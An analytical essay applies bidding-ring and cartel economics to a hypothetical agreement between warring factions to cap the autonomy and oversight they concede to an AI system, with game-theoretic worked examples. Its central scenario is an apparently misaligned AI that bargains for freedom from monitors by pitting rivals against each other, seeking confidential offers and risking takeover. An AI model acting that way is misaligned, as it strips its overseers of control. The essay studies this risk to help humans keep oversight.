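# Agreements between warring rivals to limit what they concede to AI systems

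## The agreement in question and why rivals might want it

An agreement to limit concessions to AI systems would be a form of arms control between enemies. Two hostile states, blocs, armies or companies each want help from a capable AI system, and each could get more help by giving the system more freedom or watching it less closely. Under the agreement, both sides would keep these concessions within a shared limit. The idea borrows from the economics of auctions, where bidders sometimes agree not to bid against one another, and from the history of arms control between states that expected to fight. Researchers have written little about agreements of this kind.

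Suppose two factions, A and B, have been at war for a year and neither can break the other's lines. One AI system is good enough at planning, code-breaking and weapons design to decide the war for whichever side has its full help. Both factions can use it, and neither fully trusts it. So far it has worked for both under strict controls. An officer approves every order it drafts, a team reads its logs, and each faction can switch off the copies that run on its own machines. The system then asks both factions to let it spend money and rent computing power without human approval, and to remove most of the monitors. It offers its full help to whichever faction grants more. A's generals can see the appeal, and they know B's generals have received the same proposal.

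Nobody appears to have documented a real case of an AI system bargaining with two warring factions, and the research literature offers only hypothetical ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes one that Lukas Gloor put forward in 2016, in which an AI system far more capable than people could send its source code to foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain", and promise to help them dominate the world.

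### What the AI system is asking for

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a misaligned AI system as one whose goals conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society at large. The main worry, according to Rendall and colleagues, is a system that pursues some aim of its own and harms people as a by-product, for instance by using up resources they need. Training rewards a system for what it does and reveals little about why it does it, so many different goals can produce the same good behaviour. A and B also cannot rely on testing the system first to find out whether it is misaligned. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish commercial models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

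Autonomy is an AI system's freedom to act, and to use tools, money or computing power, without human approval of each step. Oversight is humans' power to monitor the system, approve or refuse what it proposes, and shut it down. Methods of oversight include having people read logs and using software to filter a model's inputs and outputs, monitor its internal computations for signs of deception, or check what is running on the chips. A concession is any grant of autonomy or loosening of oversight that a faction makes in return for the system's help.

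AI companies already make concessions of this kind to the systems they use for their own research. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, divide the process into handing over work, review and decisions. Companies have gone furthest in handing over work. At the AI company Anthropic, the company's own system, Claude, writes more than 90 per cent of the code that goes into use. Companies are also beginning to hand over review. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Companies have handed over decisions the least, and humans still make the consequential choices about what to build and release. Pistillo and colleagues list weakening oversight among the decisions that companies might hand over later, and a faction that conceded that power would let the system set its own terms from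 then on.

These figures come from voluntary disclosures by companies that each measure differently, so they give an order of magnitude at best. They do show that people can make concessions to an AI system without it bargaining for them. Anthropic reports that Claude spends around 80 per cent of the time in its working sessions waiting for a human. Once machines do most of a job, the remaining human steps account for most of the delay, and the temptation to remove them grows, as it would for an army at war.

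### Why one faction's concession endangers both

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes how wider permissions make a misaligned AI system more dangerous. Access to military data and internal messages helps the system understand its surroundings better, and the power to issue commands lets it act on what it learns. If no human has to approve its actions, signs of trouble can go unnoticed for a long time.

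A's concessions to an AI system can also endanger B. If the system that A has freed ends up in control of A, it will have A's army, and B will have no say in how it uses that army or conducts the war. Rendall and colleagues make the same point about states that race to build superintelligence. In that case, a system that escaped control could take the place at the top of the international order that the winner might have hoped to hold. From here on, "takeover risk" means the probability that an AI system that has received concessions ends up in control at the expense of both factions.

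When one side in a conflict concedes a decision to a machine, the result can harm its rival. This nearly happened in September 1983 with a much simpler machine, a Soviet satellite system that mistook sunlight on clouds for launches and reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report a false alarm and did not pass it up for a counterstrike. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use the episode to argue for human control. It is also relevant here because Americans would have died from a Soviet concession if the Soviet command had let the warning system trigger the response. The satellite system had no goals, so the episode concerns error rather than misalignment.

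A calculation with invented figures shows why enemies might prefer a limit. Suppose two factions, A and B, each have a 50 per cent chance of winning a war if neither concedes anything to an AI system. A concession carries a 10 per cent risk of a takeover by the system, and the faction with the system's full help wins 70 per cent of the wars that end without one. If A alone concedes, A wins with probability 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent, and B with probability 27 per cent. If both make the same offer and the system picks one at random, each wins 45 per cent of the time, the average of those two figures. Both are then worse off than if neither had conceded, but neither can safely withdraw its offer alone, because its chances would drop to 27 per cent. Each also has a reason to offer slightly more than the other, so the risk will probably rise above 10 per cent.

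In this example, each faction's expected loss is half the takeover risk, however useful the system's help is. This assumes that a takeover is no worse than defeat; if it is worse, both factions lose more. A faction that puts the risk near zero therefore has little reason to want a limit, and experts disagree about how large the risk is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some find a loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to worry about.

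It is also uncertain whether war makes leaders more willing to concede control to AI systems. Kempkey and colleagues suppose that it does, because a threatened government values speed and scale more, and a depleted administration may use AI systems to fill posts it can no longer staff. They call this the most speculative part of their work and also give the opposite case, that commanders may avoid an unpredictable system because a failure in war can be devastating. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that the threat that persuades leaders to bring AI into decisions about war may be exaggerated, partly by those who sell the systems. If so, a faction could concede a great deal to match a rival that had conceded nothing.

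### The cap and its forms

A cap is an agreed upper limit on concessions. The nearest published idea is a brief passage in which Fujimoto and Benz suggest that the best arms control might be for each nation to insist that its adversaries keep human control over their military systems. A nation could do this without trusting the enemy's officers, as long as it recognized that a fully autonomous system, with no human compassion, could be worse. Fujimoto and Benz do not say where a limit should lie or consider an AI system that bargains for its own freedom.

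The cap may be zero or some higher ceiling. Both factions probably use AI systems already, so zero has to mean no permissions beyond those in force on an agreed date. A ceiling might let the system plan supply routes and order fuel without approval, but never choose a target. Both sides would keep more of the system's help under a ceiling, but they would also keep arguing about what it allows. Zero is easier to recognise, which makes it a good candidate for a focal point, a limit that stands out so clearly that each side expects the other to expect it.

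A cap may also be open or tacit. An open cap has a negotiated text and perhaps inspectors. A tacit cap rests only on shared expectations. One faction holds back, sees that its rival seems to be holding back too, and continues to do so. Enemies who refuse to meet can still have a tacit cap, though each may have a different idea of what the other has accepted. Several governments have pledged unilaterally to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, but such a pledge becomes part of a cap only when a rival's restraint depends on it.

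The parties could be states, armies in a civil war, or rival companies. States have diplomats, treaty offices and intelligence services to watch the other side. Armies in a civil war may have none of these, and their commanders may not control every unit that could make a deal with an AI system. Rival companies are at war only figuratively, but their situation is similar because each fears that the other will gain a lasting lead by removing its human checks first.

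### What a cap leaves alone

Under a cap, the factions keep fighting with every weapon it does not cover, and each still hopes to win. They need to share only the preference that neither of them loses to the AI system.

A cap also does not halt AI development, unlike agreements that restrict what gets built. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how one country could check where another keeps its AI chips, whether known computing centres are carrying out a large training run, and whether tests of a model are genuine. A faction could pass all of these checks and still give an existing model the authority to command troops. It could also train a far stronger model, keep it under strict supervision, and comply fully with the cap.

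Work on AI safety also discusses a third kind of agreement, in which AI systems ally with each other. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* considers a proposal to keep several misaligned systems in check by playing them off against each other, which would fail if the systems formed such an alliance. The cap reverses these roles, since the humans ally and the AI system gains if it can play them off against each other. A reader's comment under the online post *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* uses the word "collusion" for AI systems as well as for firms that fix prices. By the same usage, an AI system that wanted more freedom could fairly call the cap collusion.

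### Factions as bidders

The comparison with an auction runs as follows.

| At an auction | In the war |
|---|---|
| The bidders | The two factions |
| The seller | The AI system |
| The thing for sale | The system's full help |
| The price | Concessions |
| The bidders' agreement to keep bids low | The cap |
| A higher bid that breaks the agreement | Defection: a concession above the cap |

The factions' agreement closely resembles a bidding ring, a group of bidders who agree not to compete so that the seller gets a lower price. A bidding ring is the auction form of a buyers' cartel, which is any group of buyers who jointly hold down what they pay. In a procurement cartel, suppliers rig their bids for a contract so that the customer pays more. These suppliers want to raise a price, whereas the factions want to limit what they concede, but both groups face the same main difficulty: each member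 could gain by secretly breaking the agreement. The ways procurement cartels monitor and punish their members are therefore instructive.

This is an analogy, so a result about auctions has to be argued again before it applies to a war. Members of a bidding ring at an art sale usually do not mind much if another member gets the painting, but for A, the worst outcome short of a takeover is that B gets the system's help. Economists call the harm to a bidder an externality when it is worse off with a rival obtaining the item than with nobody obtaining it.

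The comparison also assumes that the AI system's goals are stable enough for it to bargain. If its aims shifted from one session to the next, it could not keep to its terms, and if it were perfectly aligned with both factions, there would be nothing to bargain about. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) states that a bargaining model of humans and AI requires each side to be able to affect the other. Humans affect the system through the labour and chips they supply and the harm they can do to it. The division between the parties then depends on the disagreement point, which is what each would have if the talks failed. In the war, an AI system negotiating with A has the alternative of a better offer from B. A cap is meant to remove that alternative. If both factions keep to it, the system must accept the limit or look for a better offer from someone outside the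 agreement.

No court has authority over two factions at war, so a cap on what they concede to an AI system would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps it because breaking it would leave that side worse off. The AI system may be able to break the cap by winning over just one faction. It could make faction A a divide-and-conquer offer, which A accepts because it fears what happens if faction B accepts and A does not. Whether the factions should want a cap at all is also disputed, and a faction that expects to lose the war without the system's help has an obvious reason to refuse one.

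## Bidding rings, and what changes when the bidders are enemies

A bidding ring has to decide which member will bid to win, what the others get for holding back, and what to do about a member who breaks the agreement. Few rings leave records of how they did this, but a group of stamp dealers in New York did. Their ring operated for 15 to 20 years, until July 1997. In *A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel*, Asker (2010) examined a full year of its activity, including more than 1,700 auctions that the dealers held among themselves.

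### How a ring works

Eleven wholesale dealers belonged to the ring that year. Before each public sale, they sent sealed bids to an agent, a New York taxi and limousine driver. Economists call this private auction a knockout. The highest bidder in the knockout would own the lot if the ring won it. The driver, or someone he hired, then bid for that dealer at the public sale, up to the amount of the dealer's knockout bid, while the other members stayed out.

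The dealers who stayed out received side payments. One lot at Sotheby's in June 1997 drew knockout bids of $9,000, $8,000, $7,500 and $5,100, and the ring bought it for $6,750. The $5,100 bidder got nothing, because he would not have won at that price. The winner kept half of the $750 gap between $6,750 and $7,500, and the two other dealers who had bid above the sale price split the rest. The winner also kept half of the $500 gap between $7,500 and $8,000 and gave the other half to the $8,000 bidder. In total the winner paid out $625, with $437.50 going to the $8,000 bidder and $187.50 to the $7,500 bidder.

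The sums at stake can be large. In 1919, when rings were still legal in Britain, 81 booksellers bought the library of Ruxley Lodge for £3,161 and then held knockouts among themselves that raised a further £10,292.

Side payments, though, gave the stamp dealers a reason to bid more than the stamps were worth to them, because a higher knockout bid earned a larger payment. As a result, the ring sometimes pushed public prices above the competitive level, and Asker estimates that outside bidders suffered at least as much damage as the sellers did. One weak member said he had joined for the payments rather than for cheap stamps, and in its early years the ring expelled another member for having the same motive. A faction that expected compensation for giving up an AI system's help would also have a reason to exaggerate how much it had wanted that help.

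Asker found no record of a dealer losing the knockout and bidding at the public sale anyway, so either no one did or no one noticed. The ring's agent, a taxi driver, did the bidding, which left members few chances to cheat openly. Two warring factions have no equivalent, because neither would let a shared agent decide what it may offer.

The economist George Stigler set out the general problem in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964). Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues summarise his account in *Bidding Rings and the Design of Anti-Collusion Measures for Auctions and Procurements*, writing that a cartel must agree on terms, detect departures and punish whoever departs. They add that it must also deal with newcomers attracted by its success.

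Stigler paid most attention to how cartels detect cheating, and he saw that customers sometimes help them do it. Many governments open sealed bids in public and read out each bidder's name and price. This protects taxpayers against corrupt officials, but it also helps procurement cartels. If the members have agreed that one firm should win a road contract and another firm undercuts it, everyone in the room learns who cheated and by how much. When a private customer keeps the bids secret, the members have to guess what the others bid. By analogy, an AI system that revealed each faction's offer to the other would help police the cap, so a system seeking concessions would have reason to ask for confidential offers.

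Kovacic and colleagues describe another difficulty inside large firms. The managers who run a cartel cannot submit every bid themselves, and their sales staff usually do not know that it exists. Those staff have earned their bonuses by winning customers from rivals, so the managers have to change the bonuses and may treat an unexpected big sale as a mistake. An army that signed a cap would have the same problem if it kept promoting commanders for ground gained, because a commander could gain ground by letting the AI system act without approval.

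### Why open bidding suits a ring

In an ascending auction, bidders call out higher prices until only one remains. In a second-price auction, they submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. In both formats, the ring sends the member who values the item most, and he bids up to his full value. Another member who breaks the agreement and bids against him gains nothing, because he would have to beat that value to win, just as he would without a ring.

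Ring members can cheat one another in a first-price auction, in which the highest sealed bid wins and the winner pays that amount. The ring profits only if the member willing to pay the most bids less than he would in honest competition. Another member can then bid slightly more, perhaps under a false name, and win the item at a low price.

Marshall and Marx (2006) proved this intuition in *Bidder collusion*. In their model, at least one bidder stays outside the ring, each bidder privately knows his own value, the values are independent, and members can pay one another before the auction. A ring that can only recommend bids can remove all competition among its members in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price one. In a first-price auction, a second member must sometimes bid just below the leader, because otherwise the leader would lower his bid and again tempt the others to beat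 it. A ring that controls its members' bids, as the stamp dealers' agent did, can remove the competition in both formats, though bids under false names make collusion less profitable in a first-price auction.

Repeating the auction does not necessarily solve the problem. If the seller announces nothing, a member who loses cannot tell whether an outsider beat him or another member cheated. Marshall and Marx point out that the ring can then deter cheating only through periods of punishment, which will sometimes follow a loss even when no member cheated. If the ring can see who won, it can punish the member who cheated.

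If an AI system took one confidential offer from each faction and accepted the better one, the contest for its help would be close to a first-price auction. If it carried each new offer to the other side and invited a reply, it would be running an ascending auction. Two factions would have one advantage over a large ring, since a sudden change in how the enemy fights would leave only one suspect for breaking the agreement. But battlefield evidence may be ambiguous, and it may arrive after the system's help has decided the war.

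### When losing to a rival costs more than the prize is worth

So far, losing bidders have only missed out on the item. *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2005) surveys auctions in which a bidder is also harmed when a rival wins, for example when competing firms bid for a patent that will lower the winner's costs. A firm will then pay up to its own gain from the patent plus the loss it would suffer if the rival got it. With several rivals, that limit depends on which of them the firm expects to win if it doesn't.

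Suppose the AI system's full help is worth 6 to faction A and 5 to faction B, and that each loses 4 if the other gets it. A will bid up to 10 and B up to 9. In an ascending auction, A wins at 9, which leaves A with −3 and B with −4. Both would have done better if neither had bid.

A ring could instead let A buy the help at the minimum price, assumed here to be close to zero. A then gains 6 and B still loses 4. If A pays B 5, each ends up 1 better off than if nobody had bought. The stamp dealers used the same arrangement, except that here the payment to B has to cover real damage as well as a lost opportunity.

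Now raise the loss from 4 to 7.

| Outcome | Loss of 4: A, B, together | Loss of 7: A, B, together |
|---|---|---|
| A and B compete, and A wins | −3, −4, −7 | −6, −7, −13 |
| A buys near zero, no side payment | 6, −4, 2 | 6, −7, −1 |
| Nobody buys | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With a loss of 7, B would need a payment of at least 7, which is more than the 6 that A gains. The best joint outcome is that nobody buys. *Core-stable bidding rings* (Biran and Forges, 2009) gives the general formula. For each bidder, add its own value to the effects that its winning has on everyone else. If the highest total is below the minimum price, the group does best by leaving the item with the seller. In the war, this corresponds to a cap of zero on concessions.

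One bidder's gain is probably smaller than its rival's loss more often in wars than in patent sales, since much of what one army gains its enemy loses. In the opening example of two evenly matched factions, A's concession raised its own chance of victory by 13 percentage points and lowered B's by 23, so A could not have compensated B out of its gain. Help that ended a stalemate quickly and spared both sides years of fighting might be an exception.

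A cap is more valuable when each faction would lose more from its rival's purchase. If neither buys, the two factions together save 7 compared with open competition when that loss is 4, and 13 when it is 7. If A is sure that B will keep to the cap, A gains 6 by secretly buying at a price near zero, however much B would lose. If A suspects that B is about to buy, buying first is worth 13 to A, its own gain of 6 plus the loss of 7 that it avoids. Bitter enmity therefore makes cheating more tempting when each side fears the other will cheat, and bitter enemies have the least reason to trust each other's word.

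At these figures, A gains from making an offer only if B doesn't learn of it before the system commits. If B does learn in time, it will bid up to 12. A can outbid that, but it ends with −6 instead of the 0 it had under the cap. Otherwise, A gets the help, concedes almost nothing, and is 6 better off.

The comparison understates the danger, because only the winner pays at an auction, whereas B shares the takeover risk from A's concession. A will therefore offer more autonomy than it would if it bore all the risk itself. A cap would spare the two factions more harm than the table suggests, but each would also risk less by breaking it, because part of the risk falls on the enemy.

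Jehiel and Moldovanu also analyze a second-price auction with a minimum price and two bidders, each of whom privately knows its own value and suffers a fixed loss if the other wins. They find that bidders whose value is below the minimum stay out and everyone else bids value plus loss, so no one bids just above the minimum. If the minimum were 2 and the loss 7, a bidder would offer either nothing or at least 9. Bids jump because a bidder deciding whether to enter compares winning with the item going unsold, while one deciding how high to bid compares winning with the rival winning. Similarly, two factions might grant an AI system nothing for months, then offer far more than the system had asked for once each thought the other was bidding.

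### Whether rivals would form a ring at all

These examples assume that everyone knows everyone else's gains and losses. *Collusion in Auctions with Externalities* (Caillaud and Jehiel, 1998) drops part of that assumption. Its buyers privately know what the item is worth to them, can pay one another, and suffer a loss if a rival wins. That loss means private information can stop colluding buyers from eliminating competition, which it does not do in a standard auction. When the loss from a rival's win is of intermediate size, the seller's best auction is one in which the buyers collude but sometimes reach an outcome that is worse for them as a group than another they could have had.

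The ring has to find out whether any member values the item enough to justify the harm to the rest, and each member's answer affects what it pays or receives. The timing of the agreement may therefore matter. Caillaud and Jehiel let a buyer refuse to join once it knows its own value. Biran and Forges instead assume that members commit before they learn their values, and show that suitable payments can then make every member willing to report honestly. If the same holds for factions, they should agree on a cap before either learns how much the AI system could do for it.

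Biran and Forges also prove that a ring of all the bidders is stable, meaning that no group of them could do better by leaving. The proof covers first-price auctions where everyone knows everyone's values and each bidder loses when a rival wins, and it assumes that the bidding follows one particular equilibrium. A ring of all the bidders can stay away from the auction and so guarantee that no member loses anything, but a smaller ring can't guarantee this by staying away, because an outsider can still buy.

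In their example, a smaller ring leaves its own members worse off. Three firms bid for one item. If all act separately, firm 1 can win at a price of 10, which leaves firms 1 and 2 with a combined loss of 9. If those two form a ring, they prefer firm 2 to win because that is worth slightly more to the pair. But firm 3 would lose 9 if firm 2 won and only 3 if firm 1 won, so it bids higher. The price rises to 12, and the ring loses 10. Two warring factions that agreed to share one AI system's help might alarm a third power in the same way.

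*Strategic collusion in auctions with externalities* (Biran, 2013) models bidders who negotiate before a first-price auction, again with complete information. Without externalities, they all join one ring and get the item for the minimum price. When the harm depends on who wins, smaller rings may form. A bidder that expects to suffer may ask for so much compensation that the others prefer to leave it out and face tougher competition. Leaving out one of two factions would end the agreement, but a cap among several states could lose a member in this way.

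Uncertainty about the AI system could also keep a faction out of an agreement. Hendricks, Porter and Tan, in *Bidding rings and the winner's curse*, study items such as offshore oil tracts, whose worth is uncertain but similar for every buyer. They find that a buyer with encouraging private information may be better off if no one colludes, which could explain why oil companies seldom bid jointly for marginal tracts in American waters. Both factions face the same uncertainty about how likely the AI system is to seize control, so one with reassuring results from its own tests might refuse a cap on concessions for the same reason.

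These results are clearer about when bidders would want a ring than about whether they would keep to it. The bidders in Biran and Forges's model can make binding agreements, but a cap on concessions to AI systems would have to be self-enforcing.

### How enemies could pay each other

When the loss is 4, both factions are better off with A's purchase than without it only if A pays B more than 4. It is not clear how A could do so, because B would spend the money on ammunition to use against A's soldiers, and a government caught sending it might fall. A could instead release prisoners, let grain ships through a blockade or withdraw from a disputed town, and a neutral state could hold funds until the fighting ended. All of these are harder to divide and value than cash, and a town that A has given up may be hard to retake if B then breaks the agreement.

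Requiring payment up front can reduce the need for trust. The stamp dealers settled their accounts every quarter, so each had to trust that the others would still be there and would pay. Marshall and Marx show that a ring in a second-price auction can instead make its designated bidder pay first. If the money does not arrive, everyone goes back to competing, and the designated bidder would rather pay than face that. A and B could do the same if A, as the designated bidder, gave B something that B could verify before giving up its chance to bid.

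Firms that cannot pay one another sometimes take turns winning contracts instead. This suits suppliers who expect hundreds of contracts, but it would not work for two warring factions, because the one that took the first turn might win the war before the second turn came.

The need for payment shrinks as the loss grows. With a loss of 7, open competition leaves A at −6 and B at −7, while a cap of zero leaves both at 0 without any payment. Bitter enemies may therefore find it easier to arrange a strict cap than mild rivals would to arrange a ring, as long as both enemies believe that the alternative is open bidding. A faction that thinks it could win the system's help unopposed will still want compensation for giving up that chance.

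A seller can also gain when the buyers have no way to pay each other. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1994), in *How (not) to sell nuclear weapons*, model a seller who can collect money even from buyers who do not get the item. When the externalities are large enough, the seller earns most by taking payments and selling nothing. The buyers can defeat this scheme by acting together only if they can arrange side payments among themselves. An AI system could in principle do the same, extracting concessions from both factions in return for helping neither.

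### How long buyers' agreements last

Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed a wide range of studies in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) and found that cartels lasted about five years on average. Many broke up within a year, while others survived for a decade or more. Economists once expected cheating to end most cartels quickly. It did end some, but new competitors and the need to renegotiate when business conditions changed were greater difficulties. Kovacic and colleagues list several long-lived examples from American court cases, including dairies that rigged school milk contracts in Florida from the early 1970s until 1988.

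In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), the same two economists analysed 81 international cartels that competition authorities had caught. Cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were less likely to break up. Those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse on their own. Retaliation may be a symptom of a failing cartel rather than the cause, and the sample excludes undiscovered cartels. Even so, the finding suggests that a cap may be hard to sustain, because warring rivals can retaliate in many ways but have few ways to compensate each other.

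Most of these cartels sold goods, but an AI system offers services and can respond to what it is offered, so agreements among employers are a closer comparison. In the winter of 1985–86, the owners of American baseball clubs stopped bidding for one another's players. Almost no player whose contract had expired received a serious offer from another club if his old club wanted to keep him. The average salary, which had been rising steeply, stayed at about $412,000 between 1986 and 1987. By the third winter, the clubs were reporting their offers to a shared "information bank", where each owner could check the others' offers. Arbitrators ruled against the owners for all three winters, and in 1990 the clubs agreed to pay the players $280 million.

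The players looked for ways around the agreement. In 1987 the outfielder Andre Dawson gave the Chicago Cubs a signed contract with the salary left blank. The club filled in $500,000, less than half his previous salary, and he was the league's most valuable player that year. Dawson's offer resembles the defection in the example, in which a buyer gets something valuable for far less than it would sell for in open competition. Bob Horner, who had hit more than 200 home runs for Atlanta, went to the Yakult Swallows in Tokyo, who were not part of the owners' agreement. The Japanese league had room for only a few foreigners, so his departure did not break the collusion.

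The US Justice Department alleged in 2010 that Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe, Intuit and Pixar had made agreements not to approach one another's employees. Executives enforced them by complaining directly to each other. When a Google recruiter contacted an Apple engineer in 2007, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, wrote to Eric Schmidt, his counterpart at Google, and Google dismissed the recruiter. About 64,000 workers later sued, and in 2015 a court approved a $415 million settlement with Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe. The agreements had worked for several years without a common agent or a knockout auction, mainly because companies could easily discover when a rival approached their employees.

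Some companies refused to join. Edward Colligan, who ran the phone maker Palm, told Jobs that such a deal was probably illegal, even after Jobs raised the possibility of patent lawsuits. Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook said under oath that in 2008 she had declined to limit Facebook's hiring of Google's staff. In late 2010, when Google was losing engineers to Facebook, it raised pay by 10 per cent across the company. By then the Justice Department's case had also ended the agreements, so competition from Facebook may be only part of the reason for the raise.

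An outsider can bring down a ring without bidding. The stamp dealers' ring collapsed because a dealer outside it alerted the authorities. A third power in a war has no such authority to call on, but it can approach the AI system. Jehiel and Moldovanu describe two established firms that have no use for a patent but will each suffer if a newcomer buys it. Either firm would pay to keep the newcomer out, but each would prefer that the other did. A and B would be in the same position if a third power started bidding for the AI system's help. Either could outbid it with a larger concession, but both might hold back in the hope that the other would make one.

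## When keeping the cap pays each side

A simple model with invented figures, which will serve as a running example, shows when a cap on concessions can be self-enforcing.

### The running example

Victory is worth 1 to each faction, while defeat and a takeover by the AI system are both worth 0. While both factions keep the cap, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning the war. If only one grants concessions, it gets the system's full help, which would raise its chance of winning to 80 per cent if there were no takeover. But once either faction grants concessions, the risk of a takeover is 30 per cent. If both grant them, their chances against each other are even again and the risk stays at 30 per cent. Since only victory has any value, each figure in the table is a faction's overall chance of victory.

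| | B keeps the cap | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the cap | A 0.50, B 0.50 | A 0.14, B 0.56 |
| A defects | A 0.56, B 0.14 | A 0.35, B 0.35 |

As in the opening example, each side's payoff is the chance that no takeover happens multiplied by its chance of victory, so a lone defector gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and its rival gets 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. A does better by defecting whatever B does. If B keeps the cap, A gets 0.56 instead of 0.50, and if B breaks it, A gets 0.35 instead of 0.14. B reasons in the same way, so both defect and get 0.35 when they could have had 0.50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the two sides will not keep a cap that rests on promises alone.

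A more dangerous AI system makes the cap easier to keep. At a takeover risk of 40 per cent, a lone defector gets 0.48, less than the 0.50 it would get if both sides kept the cap. A now does better to keep the cap if B keeps it, but still does better to defect if B defects, getting 0.30 instead of 0.12. This is a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one can leave and catch a hare alone.

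In a stag hunt the outcome depends on trust, and at these figures keeping the cap requires a lot of it. A gains only 0.02 by keeping the cap if B keeps it too, and loses 0.18 if B defects, so if A thinks B is more than 10 per cent likely to defect, A should defect too. The prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt at a takeover risk of 37.5 per cent, and as the risk rises further, the cap can survive more suspicion. At a risk of 50 per cent, each faction could believe that its rival was 40 per cent likely to defect and still prefer to keep the cap.

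All this assumes that a second concession adds nothing to the takeover risk. A system that can act freely in both armies might be far more dangerous than one that can do so in only one. Once B has defected, A gets 0.14 by holding back and would get more by matching B's concession only if the combined risk were below 72 per cent. Above that level A would rather accept the disadvantage, and B, knowing this, could defect without fear that A would do the same. The game is then chicken, in which each side wants the other to be the one that holds back.

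### How likely detection has to be

A prisoner's dilemma need not end in defection if the rival can find out and respond. Suppose A defects, and B has some probability d of noticing in time to grant the same concessions. How B could notice is a separate problem. Write p for A's chance of winning under the cap, q for its chance as a lone defector and r for the takeover risk. If B notices, A gets (1 − r)p. If B does not, A gets (1 − r)q. On average A gets

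(1 − r) × [dp + (1 − d)q],

and defection does not pay if this is no more than p. Solving for d gives the lowest detection probability that deters A:

d* = (q − p/(1 − r)) / (q − p).

With p = 0.5, q = 0.8 and r = 0.3, d* is 29 per cent. When A defects, it gains 0.06 if B fails to notice and loses 0.15 if B matches the defection, so even a fairly low chance of detection is enough to deter A.

Whether a side gains by keeping the cap depends heavily on the takeover risk. The second row of figures is for a faction that is losing the war, with a 30 per cent chance of victory under the cap and a 60 per cent chance if it alone defects.

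| Takeover risk | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection needed, evenly matched faction | 81% | 58% | 29% | none |
| Detection needed, losing faction | 89% | 75% | 57% | 33% |

Each side decides whether to defect based on its own estimate of the takeover risk. If A's scientists put that risk at 40 per cent and B's put it at 10 per cent, A has no wish to defect first, but B will do so unless it expects A to notice four times out of five. A would therefore gain by convincing B that the system is dangerous, for example by sharing its safety test results, though B might dismiss them as a trick to keep it from using its best weapon.

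If the chance of detection is exactly 29 per cent, a faction that is sure its rival will keep the cap gains nothing by either keeping or breaking it, and the slightest suspicion makes it break the cap. Better monitoring makes the cap workable between less trusting rivals, because it reduces both the gain from cheating and the loss from being cheated. If each faction has a 50 per cent chance of catching the other, a faction that cheats can expect 0.455, and one that keeps the cap while its rival cheats can expect 0.245, up from 0.14 at 29 per cent. Each faction then has reason to keep the cap even if it thinks its rival is up to 30 per cent likely to cheat. With an 80 per cent chance of detection, that limit rises to 72 per cent. Enemies rarely trust each other much, so a workable cap probably needs detection well above the minimum.

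### Why the losing side is the weak point

A losing faction gains more from an undetected defection than an evenly matched one, and it loses less if its rival matches the concession. Its chance of victory under the cap is 0.30. Defection raises that to 0.42 if nobody notices and lowers it to 0.21 if the rival responds, so it stands to gain 0.12 and to lose 0.09. The formula can also take this form:

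d* = 1 − pr / ((1 − r)(q − p)).

The product pr is the chance of victory that a takeover would destroy. A faction with almost no chance of winning has almost nothing to lose this way, and as p falls towards zero, the required detection probability rises towards certainty.

Its opponent, with a 70 per cent chance of victory, has no reason to defect. Even if the AI system's help made victory otherwise certain, a 30 per cent risk of takeover would leave its chance at 70 per cent. A cap can therefore suit the stronger side and still collapse, because monitoring has to be good enough to deter whichever faction is more tempted. Which faction that is may also change during the war. If both accepted a cap during a stalemate, when a 29 per cent chance of detection was enough to deter them, deterring one of them after it lost a battle would take a 57 per cent chance.

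Besides watching more closely, the stronger side can give the losing faction more reason to keep the cap by offering it better surrender terms. The example treats defeat as no better than a takeover, and a leader who expects the enemy to execute him may see it that way. Suppose the terms make defeat worth 0.3 to the losing faction, with a takeover still worth 0. Keeping the cap is then worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.51, and undetected defection is worth 0.7 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3), or about 0.50. The losing faction would narrowly prefer to keep the cap even if nobody could check. The offer works only if the faction believes the terms, and demands for unconditional surrender have the opposite effect.

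### Why repetition helps cartels more than armies

Cartels can last despite the temptation to cheat because their members deal with each other repeatedly. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), gives the condition for this. Two firms sell the same product at a high price and split the profit equally. A firm that slightly undercuts the other takes the whole profit once, but a price war then wipes out all future profit. If one euro of profit in the next period is worth δ euros today (δ is called the discount factor), half the profit in every period is worth 1/2 × 1/(1 − δ) times one period's full profit. This is at least as much as the firm would gain by cheating when δ is 1/2 or more.

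Most firms meet that condition easily, since it only requires an interest rate of no more than 100 per cent per period. With three firms, the minimum discount factor rises to two-thirds. The minimum is also higher for a firm with a smaller market share. If its share is s, it needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s, or 0.7 for a firm with 30 per cent of sales. Like the losing faction, such a firm has more to gain by cheating and less to lose afterwards.

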